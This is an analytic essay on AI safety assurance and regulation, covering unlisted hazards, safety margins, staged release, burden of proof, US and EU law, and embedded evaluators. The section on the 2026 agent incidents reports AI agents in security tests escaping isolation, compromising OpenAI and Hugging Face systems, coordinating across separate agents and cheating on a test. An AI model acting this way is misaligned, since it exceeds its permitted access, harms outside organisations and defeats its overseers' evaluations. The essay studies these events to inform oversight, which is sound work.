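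Random sampling from real use is the only one of the five standards that can reveal a danger nobody has thought of. It works only when the danger is fairly common and the judge recognises it as a failure. Proof covers every cause of a specified harm within the world model, so the power-line proof holds for any plan the AI system proposes, including one nobody imagined. Proof doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out.

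A safety case offers the best chance of noticing a gap because its assumptions are written down for others to examine, but someone still has to ask the right question.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity tests reached outsiders' computer systems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, plus a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute. Few people had treated these tests, which were meant to measure danger, as a source of danger themselves.

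The most serious case was OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet in July, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to communicate and cooperate. They were mainly trying to cheat on a difficult test by finding the answers elsewhere.

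The cases at Anthropic had a simpler cause, the accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

These cases involved different kinds of ignorance. The UK institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the main remaining uncertainty was how often they would take unauthorised actions. Cross reports that they did so in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Testers don't need many runs to measure a hazard this common once they have listed it.

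Anthropic's three incidents came from an error in the argument that the tests were safe, which wrongly assumed that the models had no internet access. OpenAI's incident combined an error with something closer to an unlisted hazard. OpenAI had tested the isolation and believed it worked, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also had not anticipated that agents working on different tasks would pool their efforts on this scale.

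Earlier threat models covered parts of this. Cyberattacks were already among the most common dangers addressed in company safety policies in 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, months before the disclosures. OpenAI had isolated its models because it had considered that they might do harm with internet access. But most threat models seem to have lacked the combination of a model with reduced safeguards attacking strangers during a safety test, with no malicious person directing it and no hidden long-term aim.

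On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that it needed to change how it models threats from test environments. About two weeks later, it published its claim that its threat modelling was sufficient. The statements don't strictly conflict, because the claim concerned pathways to catastrophe and these incidents were not catastrophic. But the incidents are evidence that the list of pathways could also have gaps.

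A proof about the intended test environment would have missed Anthropic's problem, because the real environment differed from the intended one. A proof about the software that OpenAI used for isolation might have exposed the flaws, if the specification had covered them.

Statistical testing could easily have missed the problem at Anthropic. The company's first review of 141,006 runs found six that were involved in the three incidents. If that rate is typical, a sample of 10,000 runs has about a 65% chance of containing none of them. The evaluators were also looking at whether models completed the exercise, so they could mistake a run that reached a real company for an ordinary result.

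Red-teamers might have found the open internet connection quickly if they had targeted the test environment rather than the model. Experts could have thought of it too, but only if someone had asked them about tests as well as releases. A safety case would have needed a premise such as "the test environment has no internet access", and a reviewer could have asked for evidence. Such a review is the most plausible way any of the standards would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it requires a safety case that covers development as well as deployment.

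### Margins and layers of protection

Some protections, such as safety margins, work without a complete list of dangers because they leave room for error whatever its cause. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction that contributed most of the energy. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Precautions designed for twice the highest prediction, or 16 megatons, would have allowed for the actual yield even though nobody knew about the reaction.

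An AI developer can set similar margins on the number of computers an agent can reach, the money it can spend or the time it can run without approval. A margin helps only if the unexpected danger acts through the quantity the developer limited. Keeping a model well below the danger level on a biology test allows for errors in the test, but not for a dangerous ability the test doesn't measure.

Independent layers of protection can stop a failure even if nobody predicted its cause. For example, an alarm can sound whenever an isolated system connects to the internet, whatever the reason. Bishop estimates that using differently designed software components reduces dangerous failures by at most a factor of 100, and that human intervention under stress may provide another factor of 10. Together they would turn a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours into an accident rate of 1 in 10 million hours, which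 is still a hundred times the limit for an aircraft function.

In the 2026 incidents, both companies ran the tests without their usual layers of safeguards because they wanted to measure what the models could do. One decision therefore removed several layers at once. A calculation that assumes the layers fail independently would miss this kind of common-cause failure.

OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

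Safety arguments can have layers too. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the Large Hadron Collider that combined three arguments. It cited the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, then argued that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any that could lose it would have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. The study's conclusion fails only if all three arguments fail.

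In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) calls such fallback arguments "backup claims". In his example, an assessor is 90% confident that the chance of an accident per mission is at most 1 in 10 million, and otherwise can say only that it is at most 1 in 100. The overall upper bound is then about 1 in 1,000. If separate evidence gives the assessor 90% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the bound falls to about 1 in 9,000. Without that evidence, tightening the main claim to 1 in 100 million would still leave the bound at about 1 in 1,000.

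### Release in stages

Another remedy is to release a system on a small scale and expand only if nothing goes wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the approval of new aircraft this way. Test flights can't justify confidence in the whole life of an aircraft type, but they may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

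Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such an expansion can go, with self-driving vehicles as their example. They call the process confidence bootstrapping. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. After a period without accidents, the assessor wants to know the chance of getting through k times as much use. In the worst case consistent with P, this is the lowest value of

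[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the period so far. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly safe one would probably survive the next stage as well. The worst case lies between them.

| Chance of no accident in the next stage | P needed for as much use again | P needed for 5 times as much | P needed for 100 times as much |
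|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 84% | 89% |
| 95% | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

A successful pilot adds useful confidence when the next stage is of a similar size. If the next stage is a hundred times larger, the assessor relies almost entirely on the confidence they had before the pilot.

Suppose an AI developer is 92% confident that its model has no catastrophic fault and gives it to 10,000 people for a month. If nothing goes wrong, the developer can then be 95% confident that about five times as much use, or 50,000 user-months, will also pass without a catastrophic failure. If it releases the model to 100 million people the next day, they will reach that amount of use in about 22 minutes.

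But a gradual release wouldn't have to take years. If each stage allows five times all previous use, the total grows sixfold each time and passes 100 million user-months after six more stages. The chance of an accident at some point is at most 8%, because the developer started out 92% confident that the model had no such fault.

Faster fleet growth shortens the period that the evidence covers. In one of the researchers' examples, a manufacturer pilots five vehicles for two years, then adds ten a month. When production starts, the period covered by 95% confidence drops to 10 months. If the manufacturer adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period never drops below about 15 months.

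The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, but AI developers often replace a model before they could complete six monthly stages. A single accident also destroys the confidence built up until then.

The record must also be accurate. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July happened in April. Until the company found them, it could have counted its tests as free of such incidents and used that record to justify larger tests.

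A pilot's most serious limitation is that it adds very little when the required confidence is very high. A 5% chance of an accident may be tolerable if the accident is a damaged vehicle, but the break-even example in this discussion allowed only about a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. To be 99.99% confident that even one more stage of the same size would avoid catastrophe, the developer would have to start about 99.96% confident that the model had no catastrophic fault.

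### Reporting incidents and undoing harm

People can learn from an unexpected failure only if they hear about it. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and found its first three incidents within another day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

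Reporting also has to work inside a company. An OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. When one of the most severe alerts is raised, its staff must now pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

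Public incident records help other developers extend their lists of hazards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that includes the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. If companies reported their incidents reliably, a record with consistent categories and human checks could also support Good-Turing estimates for the whole industry.

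Bishop's 2013 model shows how learning from failures can limit accidents, even when nobody predicted the fault or knows how often it occurs. If engineers have a 10% chance of fixing a fault each time it causes a failure, the fault will cause ten failures on average before they fix it. If only one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.01 over the life of the whole fleet. This result assumes that operators stop using the system during each repair. If they keep using it during a three-month delay, the expected number of accidents in Bishop's aviation example roughly doubles.

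In this model, most failures don't become accidents because they can be reversed. A company can cancel a stolen password, restore a damaged database or withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall private data that someone has copied or a model whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can therefore reduce the risk from unknown dangers by choosing a form of release they can withdraw, such as access through their own servers.

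If every failure is a catastrophe, the same model gives ten expected catastrophes instead of 0.01 accidents. In reality, the first catastrophe might leave nobody to repair the fault. Early users also bear the most risk, and a global catastrophe would put everyone in their position, including people who never agreed to the trial.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the disaster in question would leave no observers. Only survivors can look back at the record, so they will always find that extinction hasn't happened. For the same reason, the Earth's survival was weak evidence that particle colliders were safe. A clean record is still informative about lesser catastrophes, but people have to accept the risk while they build that record.

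Developers can instead learn from smaller failures with the same causes. Bishop and colleagues include near misses in the evidence that operators should monitor, and OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning shot". This approach works if smaller failures would usually come before a catastrophe and developers are willing to stop when they see them, but it would not help with a danger that gives no warning.

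## Who should bear the burden of proof

There is little evidence of a danger that gives no warning, so the people who approve a release may have to decide without knowing whether the model is safe. Their decision then depends on whether the developer has to prove that the model is safe or others have to prove that it is dangerous.

### Evidence, persuasion and the default

The burden of proof includes a duty to produce evidence, by running tests and handing over the results, and a duty to persuade the decision-maker. A law can give these duties to different people. It also needs a default for whether the developer releases or holds the model if the decision-maker remains unpersuaded.

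In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must both produce evidence and prove the case, and the default is acquittal. Safety laws often divide these duties. A law might require a developer to test its model and publish the results, but let the release go ahead unless a government agency proves the model dangerous. Politicians could truthfully describe this law as putting the burden on either developers or the government.

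Suppose a regulator adopts the limit from the biological weapons example, so that a model must not raise novices' success rate by 50% or more. In the developer's trial of laboratory tasks, 10 of 100 novices with only the internet succeed, compared with 14 of 100 who also have the model. The model seems to raise the success rate by 40%, which is within the limit. But the trial is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a tripling. An assessor with no other information would put the chance that the model breaches the limit at about 43%.

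If the standard of proof is 95% confidence, the developer can release this model under a rule of "release unless shown dangerous" but not under "hold unless shown safe". Two officials who agree on every number could therefore make opposite decisions if they apply different rules.

| Chance that the model breaches the limit | Release unless shown dangerous | Hold unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | Release |
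| 43% | Release | Hold |
| 97% | Hold | Hold |

The two rules give different answers whenever the chance of a breach is between 5% and 95%. If the standard were only "more likely than not", they would almost always give the same answer, and both would allow this release. Who bears the burden therefore matters more when the standard of proof is strict.

A bigger trial might not settle the question. With 1,000 novices in each group and the same proportions finishing, the interval would run from a 10% rise to a 78% rise, which still includes the limit. But the default affects whether anyone runs the bigger trial. A developer that has to hold its model until it shows safety has a reason to pay for more evidence, while one that may release on the existing evidence has nothing to gain from another trial and could lose the right to release.

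### The case for making developers show safety

Supporters of this position often cite the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This lets a government act before it has proof, but doesn't settle who must supply the proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

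The most practical argument for placing the burden of proof on AI developers is that they hold the evidence. They have the model, the training records, the logs of internal use and the staff who understand them. A regulator that had to prove danger would first have to get this evidence from the company it wanted to restrain.

Developers also gain from a release while other people carry much of the risk. A company that wrongly withholds a safe model loses money and will probably complain publicly, but if it wrongly releases a dangerous one, many of the victims may never have used its products. Giving the company the burden of proof makes it bear some of the consequences of the uncertainty it creates.

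A mistaken delay can also be reversed, but a catastrophe may not be, and the break-even rule sets a much stricter limit when losses are irreversible.

### The case against, and the replies

Critics answer that nobody may be able to prove a general-purpose model safe. The impossibility results concern much stricter claims than a regulator would need, but showing safety is still difficult in practice. If the law demands 99.99% confidence and no available method can provide it, "hold unless shown safe" amounts to a ban. Supporters can reply that the law should require a stated level of confidence that the risk is below a stated limit, rather than proof, and that a developer who cannot reach that level has learned something important about its product. That is fair, but legislators who set a standard nobody can meet should say openly that they are imposing a ban.

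Delay also harms people, and they are harder to identify. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks, such as deaths when a medicine arrives late.

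Suppose a model would prevent 1,000 deaths a month, so that delaying its release by three months would lead to 3,000 more deaths. Suppose also that releasing it now carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a billion people, or 100,000 deaths on average. The delay would save more lives than are lost by waiting if the extra work removed more than 3% of the risk. The deaths from waiting are therefore a weak argument against a delay that reduces a risk of this size.

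Another objection is that a heavy burden of proof protects large companies from smaller competitors. A $20 million assessment is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as several American states do, but a small company can also build or adapt a dangerous model. An exemption based on the model's capabilities would fit the risk better than one based on revenue, though capabilities are harder to measure. Public funding for assessments would also help small companies.

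One objection to placing the burden of proof on developers is that if a government delays the release of its own companies' models, a foreign competitor may release a similar one with weaker safeguards. A government can impose the same burden on every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, but it can't easily control what a foreign company does internally. The objection is therefore stronger against rules on development than against rules on sales. It is also less convincing as a general excuse, because companies in every country can say the same about each other.

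Finally, holding models by default gives officials power they can misuse. An administration could delay a company's model because it dislikes the company. Deadlines, published standards and court appeals reduce this danger, though each also gives a determined developer another way to get a risky model released.

Many company policies compromise by letting evidence of danger change the default. OpenAI's policy, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, does not allow the company to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The company therefore has to show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing such a model, while models below that level can be released normally. In December 2025, nine of the twelve policies in that survey set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting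 development. This approach requires the most proof from developers when the danger is greatest, but someone still has to decide whether a model has reached the level, and the evidence about that may also be inconclusive.

### Drug approval after 1962

American drug law is a useful precedent because Congress changed the default. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. But if the agency didn't object within a set period, initially 60 days, the manufacturer could sell the drug, so an official who ran out of time had in effect approved it.

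In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more data, which restarted the review period each time. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. Kelsey hadn't proved thalidomide dangerous, and a less stubborn reviewer could have let the deadline pass, which would have approved the drug automatically.

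Before 1962, manufacturers could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object. Congress amended the law that year to require the agency's approval before sale. Manufacturers also had to provide substantial evidence that the drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year after them, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused, since the decline began before 1962. Some of the lost drugs would also have been useless. When the FDA had experts review about 3,400 products approved under the old law, it eventually found over 1,000 of them ineffective.

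Part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the default itself. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more staff, and typical approval times for standard new drugs roughly halved over the next decade. A government that adopts "hold unless shown safe" for AI could avoid much unnecessary delay by paying for enough qualified reviewers. But officials may still be too cautious, because the public notices people harmed by an approved drug much more readily than patients who died waiting for one.

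Drugs are an imperfect comparison. A company can test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, and the people most at risk are usually those who take it. An AI developer can't limit the risk of a global catastrophe to a small group of volunteers, so its burden of proof is harder to meet.

### Chemicals in the United States and Europe

The United States took the opposite approach to chemicals. Its 1976 chemicals law let about 62,000 substances already on the market stay there. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome adequate measure. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. By 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office, the EPA had used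 this power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

The EPA also needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were widely exposed to it, before it could order a company to test it, so manufacturers were better off not discovering dangers. Companies that made new chemicals had to notify the agency 90 days before production but didn't have to run safety tests first. Only about 15% of their notices included health or safety test data.

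The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide safety data. For the substances of highest concern, companies need permission for each use. The European Commission estimated in 2003 that testing and registration would cost the chemicals industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years. It compared this with possible health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years, a figure that depended on rough assumptions about how much disease the regulation would prevent.

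REACH, the EU's chemicals law, produced far more data but also more animal testing, and the European Chemicals Agency has often found registration files incomplete. At first the agency had to check only 5% of the files in detail, which the EU later raised to 20%. Requiring companies to produce evidence therefore achieves little if regulators don't have time to read it. AI developers could similarly satisfy a reporting law by submitting hundreds of pages that no official is able to assess.

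Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before a company can make it, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure when it regulates existing ones. In 2024 it banned the last type of asbestos still in use, more than three decades after its first attempt. The harm done under the old system is hard to total because nobody measured most of the exposures, but asbestos shows how long a known danger can remain in use when the government bears the burden of proof.

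### Present rules for AI

In most of the rules that apply to AI, developers must produce evidence but don't have to persuade anyone before a release.

| Rule | Who must show what, and to whom | What happens in doubt | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Release goes ahead, but the Commission can restrict the model later | Partly covered, and lawyers dispute how far |
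| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; the state must prove a violation | Release goes ahead | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents to the state | Release goes ahead | Framework based on California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Release goes ahead | Framework based on California's |
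| US pre-release access | Developers may give the government access before release | Release goes ahead, unless the government persuades the developer to wait | Aimed at releases |
| US export controls | The government decides, by a standard it has not published for AI models | The government can force a withdrawal | The 2026 action concerned models already released |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. They must also decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead, but they make that decision themselves and don't have to wait for the AI Office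 to agree.

The Commission's powers come afterwards. It can now evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. It is unclear whether the law covers internal use. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests.

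California's SB 53 requires less before a release but explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may be badly designed, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives the state power to check what they disclose. This is a reasonable way to gather better evidence, if no catastrophe happens first.

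A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A state would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. They scored twelve frameworks against the practices of other high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

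Companies can also promise less in the documents that the law covers. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

New York's and Illinois's laws follow California's approach. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits can reveal that a company ignored its own framework, but they don't shift the burden of persuasion, because a company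 can release a model without a favourable audit.

The federal government has no comparable law but has intervened more forcefully. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare describes a June executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

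In practice, a developer may have to satisfy the government, but nobody has published what would satisfy it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework. Without a published standard, a developer can't know what evidence to collect, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because of its dangers or for some other reason.

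### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

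These thresholds describe severity but leave the required probability unclear. A model that will probably cause 40 deaths falls below them. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people is far more dangerous on average, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance "imminent".

Independent evaluators would examine the developers and their models and have to report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would need to make its own detailed case, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

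The draft, like the old American chemicals law, requires the government to persuade a court while the company holds most of the evidence. The company would also choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

The draft does address internal use, though partly by restricting who can intervene. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no federal body other than the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now, but says it has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

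*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, to the charge that Anthropic's draft bill places too high a burden on the government. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compares the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards, and adds that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. Anthropic also promised to revise the wording on state laws and was open to reconsidering the thresholds.

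Mowshowitz answers that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas some AI disasters can't be undone. Even for workplace hazards, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to act first on AI too, by taking a model down and then letting the developer quickly challenge the decision in court. The June withdrawal worked roughly this way but without a formal procedure, and Mowshowitz thinks it damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

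This disagreement is partly about whether the model should stay available while the court decides. Suppose a case takes 30 days. If the model stays available, the public is exposed to the risk for a month, and attackers may already have what they need when the order comes. If the model is taken down first and the official was mistaken, the developer loses a month of revenue. A short automatic suspension would limit both errors. The government would still bear the burden of persuading the court, by a set deadline, to extend it.

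### Proposals to slow development

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a broader law than the leaked draft. Its five principles are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and control of the overall pace of progress. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This waiting period would apply directly to internal use, unlike a rule about releases.

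Under a compulsory wait, nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, which is an advantage when the evidence is inconclusive. But the wait ends on schedule whatever anyone finds, unless another rule lets the government extend it.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily, including a training delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A voluntary delay is evidence that a company means what it says, but the company can end it whenever it chooses.

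Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a different proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This "hold unless shown safe" rule covers internal use if it applies to building a model as well as selling it. Its weak points are who would judge the safeguards and how to measure the limits. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game it.

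The proposals met resistance. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry takes control of its own regulation for its own benefit. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Sacks's charge deserves an answer, because leading companies can pay evaluators and withstand waiting periods more easily than their challengers can. But a waiting period that begins only when a company has a much stronger model mostly restrains the leaders. The charge fits the leaked draft better, which would have let developers choose and pay their own evaluators while making it hard for the government to act. A company's motive is a good reason to read its proposal carefully, but it doesn't by itself show that the proposal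 is bad.

Congress may soon have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. They might still face opposition from the White House.

The strictest proposal came a year earlier, in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Because the ban would apply to development,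 it would cover internal use from the start.

The statement places the whole burden on those who want to build superintelligence, and requires them to persuade scientists and the public rather than an agency. Critics can object that a minority of doubters could prevent a consensus from ever forming, and that researchers can't fully study the safety of a system that nobody may build. Supporters can reply that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and that persistent disagreement among experts about a risk of extinction is a reason to wait. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would decide that it exists, and a law would have to settle both.

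### Who judges the evidence

A developer can bear the burden of proof and still face an easy test if the people judging its evidence depend on the company. Its own staff know the system best, but their salaries, shares and friendships depend on their employer. Other industries protect internal judges with separate reporting lines. Stelling and colleagues found little such protection in AI. Seven of the twelve company frameworks they assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's gave a detailed description of a role similar to an executive risk officer.

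Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use. It also points out that much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all uses of a model. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But several of the 2026 incidents support the argument because they happened long before any release.

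In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fell short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access.

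In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, objecting first that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also accepts free tokens, which are units of AI model use that companies normally sell. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a RAND programme whose funder gets much of its money from investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

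Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes the results, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

METR's policies answer part of the objection about independence. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI companies' employees. It promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Anthropic's criteria also bar evaluators from holding shares in the company. These rules don't cover friendships or free tokens, but METR's record provides some reassurance. METR called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Jurkovic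 and colleagues, who wrote that review under the older arrangement, expected different terms in future.

The objection about size is only partly convincing. Auditors check samples rather than every transaction, and a few people who can choose what to inspect may find a serious problem. But six people can't follow everything at a company where AI agents work around the clock, so if they report no problems, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

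Nobody has a good answer to the objection about authority. An evaluator can publish a warning or resign in public, which could embarrass a company but would not stop it from deploying a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. METR describes its job as finding and publishing evidence, which is a more modest role than a bank supervisor's. Gyges's criticism is therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison with banking than against METR's work as a source of evidence.

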